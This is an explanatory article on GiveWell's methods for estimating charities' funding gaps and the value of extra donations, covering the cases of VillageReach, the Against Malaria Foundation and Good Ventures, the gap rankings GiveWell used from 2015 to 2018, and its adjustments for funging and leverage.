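# How GiveWell Estimates Charities' Funding Gaps and the Value of an Extra Donation

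## 2007 to 2014: asking what an extra donation would do

GiveWell is an American nonprofit that researches charities, mainly in global health and poverty, and publishes its findings to help donors decide where to give. Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld founded it in 2007. It recommends a short list of "top charities" and tracks the donations that result from its advice. GiveWell (2022) reported raising nearly $600 million in 2021 for the organizations it recommends.

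A charity's record shows what past donations achieved, but a donor also needs to know what would happen if the charity received more than it already expects. Average cost-effectiveness, the good done per dollar over everything a charity has spent, can differ widely from marginal cost-effectiveness, the good done per dollar by the next dollars it receives.

A hypothetical clinic spent $100,000 last year and cured 1,000 children, an average of $100 each. It expects the same income this year. Its nurses have time to cure 200 more children for $20,000, and a regular supporter has promised $5,000 of that. The remaining $15,000 is a funding gap, meaning a specific sum that a charity could spend on a specific purpose but does not expect to have. The clinic could also cure 200 children in a second town for $25,000, or $125 each, which is a second funding gap. After that, it would run out of nurses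 and have to fly in staff, so another $30,000 would cure only ten children, not the 300 that donors would expect from last year's average. The clinic's room for more funding, meaning the amount of additional money it could use well, is therefore $40,000.

GiveWell compares different kinds of programs by estimating how many times as much good a dollar does in each program as it would do if given to a very poor household. It originally relied on its estimate for GiveDirectly, a charity that makes such transfers. If curing one child does as much good as $800 in cash, the clinic's $100 cures have a multiple of cash of 8, written 8x. Cures in the second town come out at 6.4x. With flown-in staff, the multiple drops below 0.3x, so the clinic would do more good by giving the money to very poor households.

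*Room for more funding*, a reference entry on the EA Forum, a website about effective giving, points out that how far returns must fall before a charity has "no room" is a matter of definition. A donor content with 6x would fill both of the clinic's gaps, while one who insisted on 8x would fill only the first. The entry also notes an objection to the idea of a gap, which is that a curve of impact against funding describes a charity more accurately than a single cut-off.

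### Why a good program may not grow

In December 2009, GiveWell complained in *An essential question that no one is asking charities* that it had found almost no useful discussion of the problem. It suspected that large foundations could ignore the problem because, unlike individual donors, they give enough at once to dictate which projects go ahead.

Sometimes a charity is limited by something other than money. Smile Train pays surgeons in poor countries to repair cleft lips and palates, and charts on its website put the cost at $250 per operation. In *Smile Train*, GiveWell divided the charity's yearly expenses of about $85 million by the 90,000 to 95,000 operations it reported for 2008 and got a figure closer to $900. Less than half of the spending paid for surgery directly. Much of the rest went to information materials and to grants to other organizations, including some that flew in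 foreign surgeons, the model that Smile Train's charts presented as too expensive. The post also describes a 2006 inquiry about why the charity did not put everything into $250 operations. The answer was that there was a "doctor shortage".

A supporter of Smile Train replied in the comments that surgery also requires training and equipment, and that more money meant more children helped. GiveWell later noted that Smile Train's president had conceded a shortage of surgeons only in some countries, such as Somalia and Haiti, and not across the whole program. The charity's wish to make unrestricted grants to Operation Smile, a rival it had accused of inventing operations, was more telling. Still, money can ease a shortage of surgeons over time, and Smile Train (2024) reported more than $38 million in education and training grants. A donor who pays for training may be doing a great deal of good,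 but the $250 figure can't be used to estimate how much.

The Aravind Eye Care System, an Indian network of eye hospitals, used fees from paying patients to cover the cost of free operations. Its staff told GiveWell that the core program did not need donations. Gifts went to other work, such as handing out spectacles.

A charity may also want to spend money on something its donors don't have in mind. GiveWell's guide to the question cites the Children's Hunger Fund, whose advertising showed plates of food travelling to hungry children. Its communications director said that the food packs were "a small portion of what we do"; the charity also supplied beds and medicines. A charity's activities can also change with the size of its budget, so its record with $1 million is a poor guide to what it would do with $10 million.

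Earmarking a gift for a favoured program may not increase spending on that program, because the charity can move its own money elsewhere. Suppose a charity plans to spend $400,000 of unrestricted money on vaccines and $600,000 on schools. A donor then gives $100,000 for vaccines only. The charity can put the gift into vaccines, move $100,000 of its own money from vaccines to schools, and still spend $400,000 on vaccines. Although the accounts show the gift going to vaccines, its effect is to add $100,000 to spending on schools. The charity can withdraw only its own money, however, so if donors restricted $500,000 to vaccines, vaccine spending would have to rise by at least $100,000.

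Some fundraising professionals recommend the practice openly. GiveWell's *Room for more funding and fungibility* (2010) cited Michael Cervino, a fundraising consultant, who advised charities to use programs they already planned to pay for as the "poster child" of their appeals. It is less clear how often charities fully offset restricted gifts. Commenters on an earlier GiveWell post (2009) disagreed. One guessed that a restricted gift would have some real effect at perhaps half of charities, while another, who knew arts organizations, thought that they followed their own priorities unless a restriction forced them not to.

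### Scenario analysis

At first, as *Some simple ways to check “room for more funding”* explains, GiveWell tried to gain confidence in a charity as a whole, looked for warning signs in its accounts, and asked how the charity would use additional funds. The answers tended to be vague. In late 2009 GiveWell began asking more specifically what the charity would do at each of several levels of total unrestricted funding. GiveWell could later see how much money had come in, compare the charity's activities with its answer for that level, and ask about any differences. Because the question covers all unrestricted funding, moving money between accounts does not disguise the answer.

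VillageReach, a health logistics charity working in Mozambique, was the first good example. It was then GiveWell's top-rated charity, and even so it began by supplying a memo on the minimum it needed to keep going. Funders often ask whether an organization is stable, GiveWell remarked in *VillageReach’s answer to the “room for more funding” question*, and rarely ask for the most it could productively absorb. The second attempt produced this schedule:

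| Unrestricted money beyond what VillageReach held | What VillageReach would do |
|---|---|
| None | Run its logistics project in Cabo Delgado province or in part of neighbouring Niassa |
| About $400,000 | Work in both for the next year |
| A further $1.2 million | Keep both going for the full three years |
| More than that | Expand into other provinces, at about $1 million a year |

GiveWell also set its own limit, saying it would probably suspend the recommendation if more than $2.5 million arrived within a year. It expected the figures to change but valued them because they were concrete enough to hold VillageReach to. By early 2011 the charity had met its short-term need and had room for about $1.4 million more over several years. In late 2011 the economics blog Marginal Revolution (2011) reported that VillageReach was no longer GiveWell's top-ranked charity, after receiving over $2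 million through GiveWell's recommendation. That total was close to GiveWell's limit, though it took two years to arrive.

GiveWell also asked what extra donations would do for the Nurse-Family Partnership, which sends nurses to visit low-income mothers in the United States. GiveWell knew of no organization in its field with stronger evidence. But the partnership's national office had secured about $50 million in commitments in 2007, which GiveWell estimated from its cash-flow projections would fund it through 2015. The office aimed to eventually support itself with fees from local programs, so it was unlikely to use extra donations to reach more families sooner. GiveWell concluded in *Nurse-Family Partnership and room for more funding* (2010) that new donations would in effect be "held for a rainy day".

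A reader of that post objected that if every donor acted on such advice, the charity would collapse. GiveWell replied that it starts from the income a charity expects from other sources and assumes that donors who follow GiveWell will give nothing, even if they gave the year before. "No room" is therefore advice to people who give because of GiveWell's analysis, and someone who supports the charity for other reasons may do well to continue.

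In December 2009, *Going deeper on “room for more funding”* described a different check for charities that make grants to other organizations. GiveWell asked these charities for strong proposals that they had turned down or underfunded for lack of money. The proposals had to be strong because a grantmaker may reject most applications and still fund every good one. The Against Malaria Foundation (AMF), which buys insecticide-treated bednets for partners to distribute, gave what GiveWell called a stellar response. Its files made it fairly clear that only a lack of money kept it from providing more nets. However, the files covered small projects, and AMF would soon have far more money than projects of that size could use.

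### The Against Malaria Foundation, 2011 to 2014

GiveWell ranked AMF first in late 2011. AMF was then just starting its largest distribution to date, of about 270,000 nets in Malawi. Over the next two years GiveWell tracked $10.6 million in donations to AMF prompted by its advice, and by November 2013 AMF held enough to buy about 4 million nets. In that time AMF had closed only one more deal, worth about $1 million.

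GiveWell explained the problem in *Change in Against Malaria Foundation recommendation status (room-for-more-funding-related)*. AMF had outgrown its former nonprofit partners and now had to negotiate with governments, which could choose among funders. The Global Fund and the US President's Malaria Initiative could supply most or all of a country's nets. AMF could do so only where the shortfall was about 4 million nets or fewer, and it asked for more detailed data in return on who received nets and whether they used them. It also preferred to pay only for nets and have others pay for shipping, distribution and monitoring. According to GiveWell's *Against Malaria Foundation (AMF)* (2012), AMF had said that its partners had never had trouble finding that money, but that larger distributions might be different. A deal in Sierra Leone fell through in September 2013.

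AMF mostly blamed its insistence on safeguards against theft. "It is straightforward to find people who want and need nets," it replied, adding that it could have distributed every net it could buy if it had accepted heavy losses. GiveWell agreed that the world was short of nets but doubted whether AMF could soon turn another donation into nets. Another few million dollars would require AMF to find still more deals without making it a more important partner, whereas $30–40 million might help because AMF could then supply a whole country. GiveWell suspended the recommendation until AMF had committed most of its money. It stood by the original ranking but admitted that it had underestimated how much its own recommendation would change the kind of work AMF had to do.

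Giving What We Can, a society whose members pledge part of their income to charity, kept AMF on its list. In *Why we continue to recommend the Against Malaria Foundation* (2013), it reported that AMF was highly confident of allocating all its funds within six months and wanted another $5 million for decisions due by the end of March. It noted that the new negotiations involved fewer partners than the one in Sierra Leone, and argued that if they dragged on, nets bought later would do about as much good. GiveWell's staff told Giving What We Can that AMF would more likely than not disburse the money within six months, and that giving to it was defensible, though they thought waiting was wiser. For donors who wanted both to give and to wait, Giving What We Can offered to take the money at once and hold it until the spring.

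In March 2014 AMF agreed to fund 676,000 nets in the Democratic Republic of Congo for about $1.9 million, its largest distribution so far. Giving What We Can, in *An update on AMF* (2014), saw this as some vindication, since AMF had kept its monitoring rules and found a partner to pay the other costs. It was also disappointed, because this was the smallest of the three deals it had hoped would be settled by then. GiveWell welcomed the agreement in *Against Malaria Foundation finalizes distribution agreement for ~676,000 nets* but kept the suspension.

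By June the six-month forecast had failed. GiveWell (2014) found that AMF held $14.8 million and had committed $8 million of it, some to distributions as late as 2017. Negotiations worth $12.85 million had collapsed. Most of that sum was for a second Congolese distribution. AMF and the distribution partner could not agree on verification and monitoring in time to secure a co-funder whose own budget was shrinking. GiveWell had identified this kind of obstacle the previous November.

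So GiveWell was right about the pace, but a gift to AMF in December 2013 was not necessarily a mistake. AMF's *News for 2014* (2014) explained that it would not open serious talks without money in hand. It also planned 18 to 24 months ahead, so cash that looked idle was partly what allowed it to negotiate. How much the delay mattered also depends on the alternative. In late 2014, GiveWell's rough estimates in *Our updated top charities* put both bednets and deworming at 5 to 10 times the value of cash transfers. By those estimates, money spent on nets a year or two late would still do more good than the same amount given as cash immediately. GiveWell had said much the same about a sizable part of AMF's unspent money in a 2013 reply to a reader. The delay would matter more if the alternative were a deworming charity that could spend the money at once. Giving What We Can's case holds up on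 the eventual use of the money, and its offer to hold donations until the spring looks better in hindsight than its confidence in AMF's timetable.

GiveWell restored the recommendation in November 2014. By then, AMF had signed two large agreements with a new partner, IMA World Health, and had spent or committed much of the money it had raised earlier. It was also considering distributions that would cost nearly $36 million. In *Against Malaria Foundation (AMF)* (2014), GiveWell again examined what AMF could do with different amounts of extra money. With $10 million more, AMF would mostly consider distributions of 1 to 2 million nets, but with over $20 million it could consider about 5 million at a time and bargain harder.

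GiveWell thought AMF could conceivably absorb $25 million but set a cautious target of $10 million. AMF already had $6.8 million available, so another $10 million would give it about twice the $8.4 million it had committed that year to distributions before 2016, and another $25 million would give it nearly four times as much. Good Ventures, a foundation that works closely with GiveWell, supplied half of the $10 million. GiveWell (2015) reported that three distributions then ran late, but AMF's *News for 2015* (2015) reported that by December 2015 it had finished or begun handing out 1.37 million nets. By then GiveWell was ranking AMF's remaining funding gap against those of its other top charities.

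## 2015 and 2016: sorting and ranking funding gaps

In 2014, GiveWell's top charities other than GiveDirectly had room for about $18 million in total, and GiveWell expected donors to fill the most important gaps. According to GiveWell's *Our updated top charities for giving season 2015* (2015), those charities could now use more than $100 million, and GiveDirectly could use another $80 million or more. Good Ventures was ready to give tens of millions of dollars and had asked GiveWell how much to give and to whom.

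Until then, GiveWell had discussed each charity's room for more funding as a single figure. That figure could include money the charity would spend in the next 12 months, money it needed to avoid slowing down, and money that might affect how large it could eventually grow. These differences mattered less when gaps were small, but AMF's gap was now $98.2 million. The first few million dollars would let AMF enter another country, while it probably wouldn't spend the last few million that year. GiveWell therefore began to rank funding gaps instead of charities, so that a weaker charity's first few million could rank above a stronger charity's last few million.

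### Three kinds of gap

GiveWell called a gap *capacity-relevant* if filling it would be especially important to a charity's growth as an organization, such as by letting it hire fundraisers, enter a new country, or avoid cuts that would damage its prospects. GiveWell gave these gaps high priority because filling them could improve its options for recommendations in later years. For example, early donations had let GiveDirectly grow from a few hundred thousand dollars a year to more than $10 million, and without them it might have had far less room for more funding in 2015. GiveWell admitted that these gaps were hard to distinguish from others, since almost any donation affects how an organization develops.

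An *execution* gap is money that would let a charity do more of its core program, with little other benefit. GiveWell divided these gaps into three levels. A charity with less than its Level 1 amount would more likely than not have to limit its program in the coming year for lack of money. With the Level 2 amount, it had about an 80% chance of avoiding this, and with the Level 3 amount, it had about a 95% chance. The amounts are running totals, but GiveWell listed each gap as the extra money needed to get from one level to the next.

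GiveWell also wanted every top charity to receive at least $1 million because of its recommendation, even if the charity never ranked first. This *incentive* grant gave other charities, and people thinking of founding one, a reason to try to meet GiveWell's criteria.

GiveWell calculated AMF's gap from five deals, worth $70.4 million, that AMF was negotiating in four countries. AMF held $18.5 million, and GiveWell expected it to receive another $1.6 million by the end of January 2016 from donors GiveWell did not influence. Subtracting this $20.1 million left a gap of $50.3 million. The first $6.5 million was capacity-relevant, because it would pay for a distribution in a fifth country with a fifth partner. The other $43.8 million was Execution Level 1.

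The calculation counts every deal at full value, even though some might fall through, because AMF could keep negotiating the deals only if it had the money to complete them. GiveWell called the funding a good but risky bet. AMF had reached no new distribution agreements in 2015, and slow deals had led GiveWell to suspend its recommendation of AMF two years earlier. GiveWell thought the likely worst case was that AMF would spend the money slowly or return it.

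Deworm the World, a program of the nonprofit Evidence Action, helps governments treat schoolchildren for parasitic worms. It wanted $11.25 million to commit to three years of work in two new countries, probably Pakistan and Nepal. It had or expected to receive $3.6 million, which left a gap of about $7.6 million, all of it capacity-relevant. Evidence Action had also received about $2.4 million in unrestricted donations over the previous year, and it might move some of that money to its other programs if donors filled Deworm the World's gap.

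The amounts depended heavily on judgment. GiveWell assumed that GiveDirectly could spend $12.1 million in Uganda, and counted all of it as capacity-relevant. A second country would protect GiveDirectly if it could no longer work in Kenya, and would test its model where mobile payments were less developed. Another $16.5 million would let GiveDirectly double its spending in Kenya. GiveWell guessed that the charity could shrink to half its current size and still grow back as quickly as before, so it counted only $8.25 million of this as capacity-relevant. Subtracting the $10.6 million already available from the $20.35 million total left about $9.8 million, and GiveWell treated the first $1 million of that as the incentive grant.

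The Schistosomiasis Control Initiative (SCI), which supports government deworming programs in Africa, had no capacity-relevant gap. GiveWell had little idea how SCI would spend extra money and did not expect to be able to find out afterwards.

### The 2015 ranking

GiveWell ranked the gaps by their type, the quality of the charity and the good its program did per dollar. It estimated AMF's and Deworm the World's programs at about 10x and SCI's at about 5x. In the table below, amounts are in millions of dollars, and gaps with the same priority are tied.

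| Priority | Gaps | Advised for Good Ventures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Deworm the World, capacity-relevant (7.6); AMF, capacity-relevant (6.5); GiveDirectly, incentive (1.0); SCI, incentive (1.0) | 16.1 |
| 2 | GiveDirectly, capacity-relevant (8.8); Deworm the World, Level 2 (3.2); AMF, Level 1 (43.8) | 28.3 |
| 3 | SCI, Level 1 (4.9); AMF, Level 2 (24.0) | 0 |
| 4 | Deworm the World, Level 3 (8.2); AMF, Level 3 (24.0); SCI, Level 2 (11.6) | 0 |
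| 5 | GiveDirectly, Level 1 (24.8); SCI, Level 3 (8.8) | 0 |
| 6 | GiveDirectly, Level 2 (20.9) | 0 |
| 7 | GiveDirectly, Level 3 (28.6) | 0 |

GiveWell ranked Deworm the World's Level 2 gap unusually high because it thought the charity's growth might depend on the money if the charity turned out to need it, which GiveWell considered unlikely.

GiveWell advised Good Ventures to give $44.4 million, starting at the top of the list. The first tier took $16.1 million, which left $28.3 million for three tied gaps totalling $55.8 million. GiveWell's rule for ties was to give each gap the same amount until one was full, then do the same with the rest. Each gap first received $3.2 million, which filled Deworm the World's gap. GiveDirectly and AMF then received another $5.6 million each, which filled GiveDirectly's gap. The last $7.5 million went to AMF, for a total of $16.3 million from this tier.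 Sharing the money in proportion to the size of the gaps would have given AMF about $22 million, so the rule favoured the smaller gaps.

Across both tiers, AMF would receive $22.8 million, Deworm the World $10.8 million, GiveDirectly $9.8 million and SCI $1 million. AMF would still be $27.5 million short of its Level 1 amount. GiveWell expected other donors to give about $15 million by the end of January, and AMF could use all of it, so GiveWell told them to give to AMF.

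Leaving funding needs aside, GiveWell judged Deworm the World to be as strong as AMF. But after Good Ventures' grant, Deworm the World would have only about a one-in-five chance of needing its next dollar that year, so GiveWell ranked it third for other donors. SCI ranked higher because its Level 1 gap was still open, even though GiveWell thought its programs were about half as cost-effective as Deworm the World's.

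### Why Good Ventures left gaps open

The founders of Good Ventures, Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, planned to give away most of their wealth during their lifetimes. According to GiveWell's *Good Ventures and giving now vs. later* (2015), Good Ventures could make larger grants to the top charities and still stay within a budget of 5% of that wealth per year. GiveWell's main concern was how other donors would react.

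If Good Ventures waited until February and then filled whatever gaps remained, someone who gave AMF $100 in December would reduce Good Ventures' grant by $100 and leave AMF no better off. GiveWell uses the term "funging", from "fungibility", for displacing money that another funder would have spent on the same program. Most donors would not notice, but GiveWell did not want its advice to appeal only to people who misunderstood it. Good Ventures could instead match individual donations dollar for dollar, which would encourage donors but let them determine the size and division of its grants. GiveWell preferred "splitting", in which Good Ventures commits in advance to a fair share, whatever others do.

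Good Ventures was to give the greater of two amounts, the gaps GiveWell regarded as "must-fund" or half the total of the gaps that were clearly better than cash transfers and suitable for individual donors. The must-fund gaps were the first tier plus GiveDirectly's capacity-relevant gap, and came to $24.9 million. For the larger total, GiveWell counted the first eight gaps on its list and half of the ninth, AMF's Level 2 gap, which came to $88.8 million. Half of that was $44.4 million, the greater of the two amounts. GiveWell chose 50% largely to avoid basing the share on a forecast of what individuals would give.

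One reader, Jamie Cassidy, suggested that Good Ventures should pay for all the must-fund gaps and half of the rest, or $56.85 million. Holden Karnofsky replied that, in the long run, he wanted individuals to cover half of a pool that included the must-fund gaps.

Ben Hoffman, who had previously worked with GiveWell, wrote a series of critical blog posts about it. The first, *GiveWell*, rejected the idea of a fair share. Hoffman argued that donors whom Good Ventures displaces will usually give to something else, and that their next choice is probably good too, since they had picked the same charity as Good Ventures. He concluded that Good Ventures should compare the top charities only with its own next-best use of the money, and fill their gaps if they are better or give them nothing if they are worse. Karnofsky had said in a comment that current opportunities were probably better than later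 ones, though he was very unsure. GiveWell estimated that AMF saved a child's life for about $3,500. Hoffman wrote that leaving AMF's gap open allowed small donors to keep saving lives at that cost, but also meant that more children would die of malaria.

Hoffman also repeated a point made by Carl Shulman, a researcher who later influenced Karnofsky's thinking on the subject. Any gap that small donors leave open will add to the charity's measured gap the following year, and so to Good Ventures' next grant. Splitting therefore delays and weakens funging but doesn't eliminate it. In a second post, Hoffman considered the defence that Good Ventures could find better uses for money than other donors. He argued that even if this were true, it would support giving the top charities as little as possible, or nothing, rather than a fixed share.

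GiveWell thought that support from individuals could grow greatly, and that if a foundation filled every gap, they would have nothing to fund. In his replies to readers, Karnofsky added that many donors disliked some of Good Ventures' more speculative grants and should not have to pay for them indirectly. He also thought that little was lost if Good Ventures held on to its money, because it would still spend it on good opportunities later. A commenter on Hoffman's post questioned whether displaced donors would do so well elsewhere, since most could not evaluate charities as GiveWell does and some would stop giving.

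Hoffman's choice between funding all of a gap and funding none of it applies only if each extra dollar does about as much good as the last. If returns fall, Good Ventures should stop when its money would do more good elsewhere, which may be before the gap is filled. Hoffman accepted that most of the 2015 grants might fit this pattern, with AMF's $16.3 million as the exception. Karnofsky said a survey might change his mind about whether donors would drift away, though he worried most about the least engaged donors, who are difficult to survey.

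Leaving AMF's gap open had a downside. Even if all of the expected $15 million went to AMF, it would still be $12.5 million short of its Level 1 amount, and GiveWell's *Our updated top charities for giving season 2016* (2016) reported that AMF had to put some plans on hold in mid-2016 for lack of money. If GiveWell was right in 2015 that current opportunities were probably better than later ones, a larger grant to AMF would have been justified unless it led other donors to give much less.

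### What changed in 2016

AMF made the progress GiveWell had hoped for sooner than Deworm the World did. AMF completed a distribution in Ghana and committed money in three more countries, including $28 million in Uganda, its largest agreement by far. Deworm the World had paid for a survey of worm infections in Pakistan but had not entered the second new country that the grant was meant to help it reach. GiveWell concluded that Deworm the World had limited room for more funding.

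Good Ventures also stopped basing its total on the size of the gaps. It set a budget of $50 million for GiveWell's top charities, on the advice of the Open Philanthropy Project (now Coefficient Giving), its joint venture with GiveWell. In *Good Ventures and Giving Now vs. Later (2016 Update)*, Karnofsky (2016) reversed his view of the "last dollar", the money that Good Ventures would save and spend at the end. He now guessed that it would do more good than an immediate gift to the top charities.

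As a rough illustration, Karnofsky supposed that there were four possible uses for billions of dollars, such as work on pandemics or farm animals, each with an independent 10% chance of being five times as good as the top charities. The chance that at least one is that good is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%. The last dollar is then worth at least 0.34 × 5, or 1.7 times as much as a dollar given to the top charities now, even if it does no good otherwise. The conclusion depends on the 10% figures, which Karnofsky offered only to show how the reasoning works, and he called his view tentative and unstable.

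By Hoffman's reasoning, this view would justify giving the top charities much less, or nothing. Karnofsky kept the amount close to the previous year's because he did not want to disrupt other people's plans every time his opinion changed, and because he wanted some of the money to go to causes that most people recognize as worthwhile. He still preferred splitting when coordinating with other donors was hardest, but splitting no longer determined how much the top charities received. He admitted that he had spent too much of 2016 on coordination and too little on the last dollar.

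GiveWell kept its three kinds of gap but used them differently. It raised the incentive grant to $2.5 million. It labelled only the first $2 million for Sightsavers, a charity new to the list, as capacity-relevant, because results from a few of the charity's deworming programs might persuade GiveWell to support it at a much higher level.

GiveWell now sometimes split a single level into parts with different ranks. It estimated that AMF had a 50% chance of being able to use at least $87 million. AMF would have about $9 million of its own, which left a Level 1 gap of about $78 million. After the incentive grant, GiveWell ranked the next $8.5 million fourth, a further $18.6 million tenth, and the remaining $49 million or so below the gaps on its list. AMF would commit the later money to distributions in 2019 and 2020, and it was less clear whether other funders would have paid for those anyway.

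GiveWell based its 2016 advice to other donors on this list. Once Good Ventures' budget and $1 million held by GiveWell had run out, the next two gaps were $13.5 million for AMF and $4.5 million for SCI. GiveWell expected about $18 million from donors who followed its advice on where extra money would do the most good, so it told them to give 75% to AMF and 25% to SCI.

### Gaps and curves

In a simple gap model, every dollar does the same amount of good until the gap is full, and further dollars do none. In *Defining returns functions and funding gaps*, Dalton (2017) contrasted such models with "returns functions", which are curves of impact against funding. According to a summary by the reference website Effective Altruism Concepts, Dalton and Cotton-Barratt (2017) preferred the curves in *Selecting the appropriate model for diminishing returns* because returns generally fall smoothly.

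The expected good from each extra dollar tends to fall gradually even for a charity like AMF, whose actual results rise in steps because it needs enough money to cover a whole district or country before a distribution can go ahead. This holds if the charity starts with its best projects and donors do not know exactly where the steps are. Donors should then often fund several charities partway, moving to another whenever the next dollar would do more good there.

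The execution levels already gave a rough curve of how the chance of needing more money fell as funding rose. With another $50 million, AMF had about a 50% chance of needing more in the coming year. The chance was 20% with $74 million and 5% with $98 million. For simplicity, we can assume that money a charity does not need within the year does no good. At 10x, a dollar to AMF is then worth 5x to 10x in its Level 1 gap, 2x to 5x in Level 2, and 0.5x to 2x in Level 3. SCI's programs were at 5x, so a dollar to SCI is worth 2.5x to 5x in its Level 1 gap and 1x to 2.5x in Level 2. These figures fit well with GiveWell's 2015 ranking, which tied AMF's Level 2 gap with SCI's Level 1 gap, and AMF's Level 3 gap with SCI's Level 2 gap.

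GiveWell put GiveDirectly's capacity-relevant gap in the same tier as AMF's Level 1, even though cash transfers are worth 1x by definition. For the two gaps to be equally valuable, the benefits to GiveDirectly's growth would have to be worth at least four times as much as the transfers. GiveWell gave reasons for thinking this growth was valuable, but the size of the benefit was a matter of judgment.

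GiveWell agreed that returns probably fall as a charity receives more money, and gave this as a reason for splitting levels in 2016. Dalton and Cotton-Barratt are probably right about the general shape of returns, but donors can't use the curve without an estimate of it. In a note on its advice to Good Ventures, GiveWell (2018) wrote that it did not yet have a model it felt confident in of diminishing returns within a gap. The note concerned Malaria Consortium, which gives children preventive drugs during the malaria season. The charity could use about $70 million, at an estimated average of 8.8x, and GiveWell recommended $26.6 million. If returns did fall across the gap, the first $26.6 million would do more good per dollar than the average, so GiveWell did not see diminishing returns as a reason to prefer other charities.

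GiveWell was still using the execution levels in March 2017, when it estimated that it had left more than $100 million of Level 1 and Level 2 gaps unfilled in 2016, excluding GiveDirectly's (GiveWell, 2017). By November 2018 it had dropped the levels and the capacity-relevant label from its allocation. It kept the incentive grants, but now listed a charity's gaps by country, each with its own multiple of cash, where it had enough detail.

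## 2017 to 2020: pricing each gap and adjusting for other funders

By 2019, GiveWell was measuring each charity's funding gap over about three years. In *Top Charities' Room for More Funding* (2019), GiveWell started with the total a charity said it could use well in that time, often broken down by country and year. As before, it then subtracted what the charity already held or could expect from its regular donors.

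In November 2019, Malaria Consortium had enough money to run its seasonal malaria program in Nigeria, Burkina Faso and Chad through 2021, at about $30 million a year. Its runway, the time a program can continue on money already held or promised, was therefore about two years. A new donation would pay for work in 2022, which would cost $33 million, or $36 million if the charity added a fourth country. Malaria Consortium had to order the drugs for that work by the middle of 2021. GiveWell ranked this gap first. It ranked a $36 million gap at AMF second, because it thought the two were equally cost-effective but rated AMF lower as an organization. But in the first half of 2020, after a single donor gave Malaria Consortium $8 million, GiveWell judged the charity's remaining needs less urgent than AMF's.

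Expected income could eliminate a gap. SCI had no identified gap in November 2019 because the British government was about to fund its work in several countries and SCI did not yet know what that money would not cover.

Reserves, which a charity does not expect to spend unless its income falls short, were harder to count. Deworm the World held $10.5 million in reserve and wanted another $7.5 million, so that its reserve would equal a year's budget. It also wanted $1.7 million to continue its work in India in 2022. GiveWell estimated the value of this funding at 100x but gave the request low priority, because the reserves could already cover it and because GiveWell generally counted no more than three years of runway. A longer runway would not affect what the charity did in the next year.

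Subtracting expected income also means that a gift to one charity can end up helping another. GiveWell (2021) describes a case in which it has $15 million to allocate and two excellent opportunities. The better one needs $5 million for vitamin A supplements, and the other needs $20 million for bednets. GiveWell would fully fund the first and put the remaining $10 million into nets. If a donor then gave $1,000 directly for vitamin A, GiveWell could give that program $1,000 less and spend the money on nets.

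### The 2018 allocation

In November 2018, GiveWell advised Good Ventures to give $64.0 million. This included an incentive grant of $2.5 million to each of the eight top charities and $100,000 to each of eight "standout" charities outside the main list, which left $43.2 million.

To divide it, GiveWell looked for the most cost-effective gap that it could not fill completely, which was Malaria Consortium's gap of about $70 million, at 8.8x. Every dollar for another charity would be a dollar less for Malaria Consortium, so GiveWell compared each of the other gaps with this one on its multiple of cash, the quality of the organization and any special reasons for or against filling it.

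| Charity | Average multiple of cash | GiveWell's rating of the organization | Advised grant ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaria Consortium | 8.8x | Very strong | 26.6 |
| Deworm the World | 14.6x | Very strong | 10.4 |
| Sightsavers (deworming) | 12.0x | Moderate | 9.7 |
| Helen Keller International (vitamin A supplements) | 7.0x | Strong | 6.5 |
| AMF | 7.3x | Moderate | 2.5 |
| SCI | 8.3x | Relatively weak | 2.5 |
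| The END Fund (deworming) | 5.4x | Moderate | 2.5 |
| GiveDirectly | 1x | Very strong | 2.5 |

Helen Keller International received more than SCI despite a lower average, partly because GiveWell could separate its gaps by country. GiveWell estimated its programs in Mali and Niger at 9.9x and its program in Burkina Faso at 9.0x, and funded all three in full. GiveWell still had only an overall estimate for SCI. This was 8.3x, close to the baseline, and SCI's weak rating was the deciding factor.

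GiveWell (2019) later explained that it based such ratings on signs like whether a charity met deadlines, volunteered its mistakes and gave considered answers to questions. It warned that these signs might be poor guides to how well a charity ran its programs, and that a good impression on one point could influence its view of the others.

The incentive grants were expensive by GiveWell's own estimates. The $2.5 million for GiveDirectly, which GiveWell rated at 1x, would do about as much good as $284,000 for Malaria Consortium.

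Deworm the World's grant shows how much GiveWell still decided outside the model. The charity's programs in Pakistan (6.2x) and Nigeria (4.7x to 7.0x, depending on the state) fell below the baseline, but GiveWell funded them because they were already running and closing them would be costly and disruptive. As a compromise, it paid for two years of runway instead of three. GiveWell treated Helen Keller International's programs the same way. It kept funding the charity's work in Côte d'Ivoire at 6.6x but declined to start a program in the Democratic Republic of Congo at 7.4x. Closing a program may well waste staff, training and goodwill, but GiveWell didn't estimate that loss, so it is unclear how far below 8.8x a program could fall before GiveWell would stop funding it.

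GiveWell also declined to provide $4.8 million for deworming in Indian states that other funders had previously supported, even though it estimated this work at more than 20x. It worried that funders would be more willing to abandon good programs if they could count on GiveWell to take over. The estimate was also probably too high, because GiveWell modeled Deworm the World as delivering the treatment when its main role was advising the government.

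Deworm the World wanted another $12.2 million for its reserves, but GiveWell declined to fund this because it had not yet worked out how valuable larger reserves would be. GiveWell's grant was unrestricted, however, so the money could still go to reserves. Deworm the World said it would rather build its reserves than extend its runway in Kenya, for which GiveWell had allowed $1 million.

GiveWell followed Sightsavers' priorities over its own estimates. Sightsavers sorted its gaps into high, medium and low priority, and GiveWell funded the first two groups, so a program in Guinea-Bissau at 2.4x received $0.7 million while a $1.8 million expansion in Cameroon at 15.4x received nothing. GiveWell reasoned that its figures for how heavily people in each place were infected with worms were among the least certain in its model, and that Sightsavers might know of advantages the model missed. Sightsavers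 also had no existing work in that part of Cameroon. If the estimates for individual countries are unreliable enough to justify deferring to the charity, they are also a weak basis for choosing between Sightsavers and Malaria Consortium.

### Leverage and funging

From late 2017, GiveWell's multiples included an explicit adjustment for other funders. It covered both funging, which means displacing other funders' money, and *leverage*, which means causing other funders to spend money on a program instead of elsewhere.

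GiveWell had long distrusted claims of leverage. In *Leverage in charity* (2011), it gave the example of SCI, which had received deworming drugs from the charity World Vision and pointed out that $1 from a donor would therefore buy more than $1 of treatment. The funders who paid to ship and distribute AMF's nets could make the same claim about their own money. By this logic, a charity could ask 50 million people for $1 each, on condition that they all gave, and tell each of them that their dollar had leverage of 50 million to one.

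GiveWell also saw no reliable way to tell which funders were influencing others. World Vision, for example, might have been willing to pay for the whole program and have given only the drugs so that others would cover the rest. SCI's donors would then be saving World Vision money. GiveWell therefore counted all of a program's costs, no matter who paid them.

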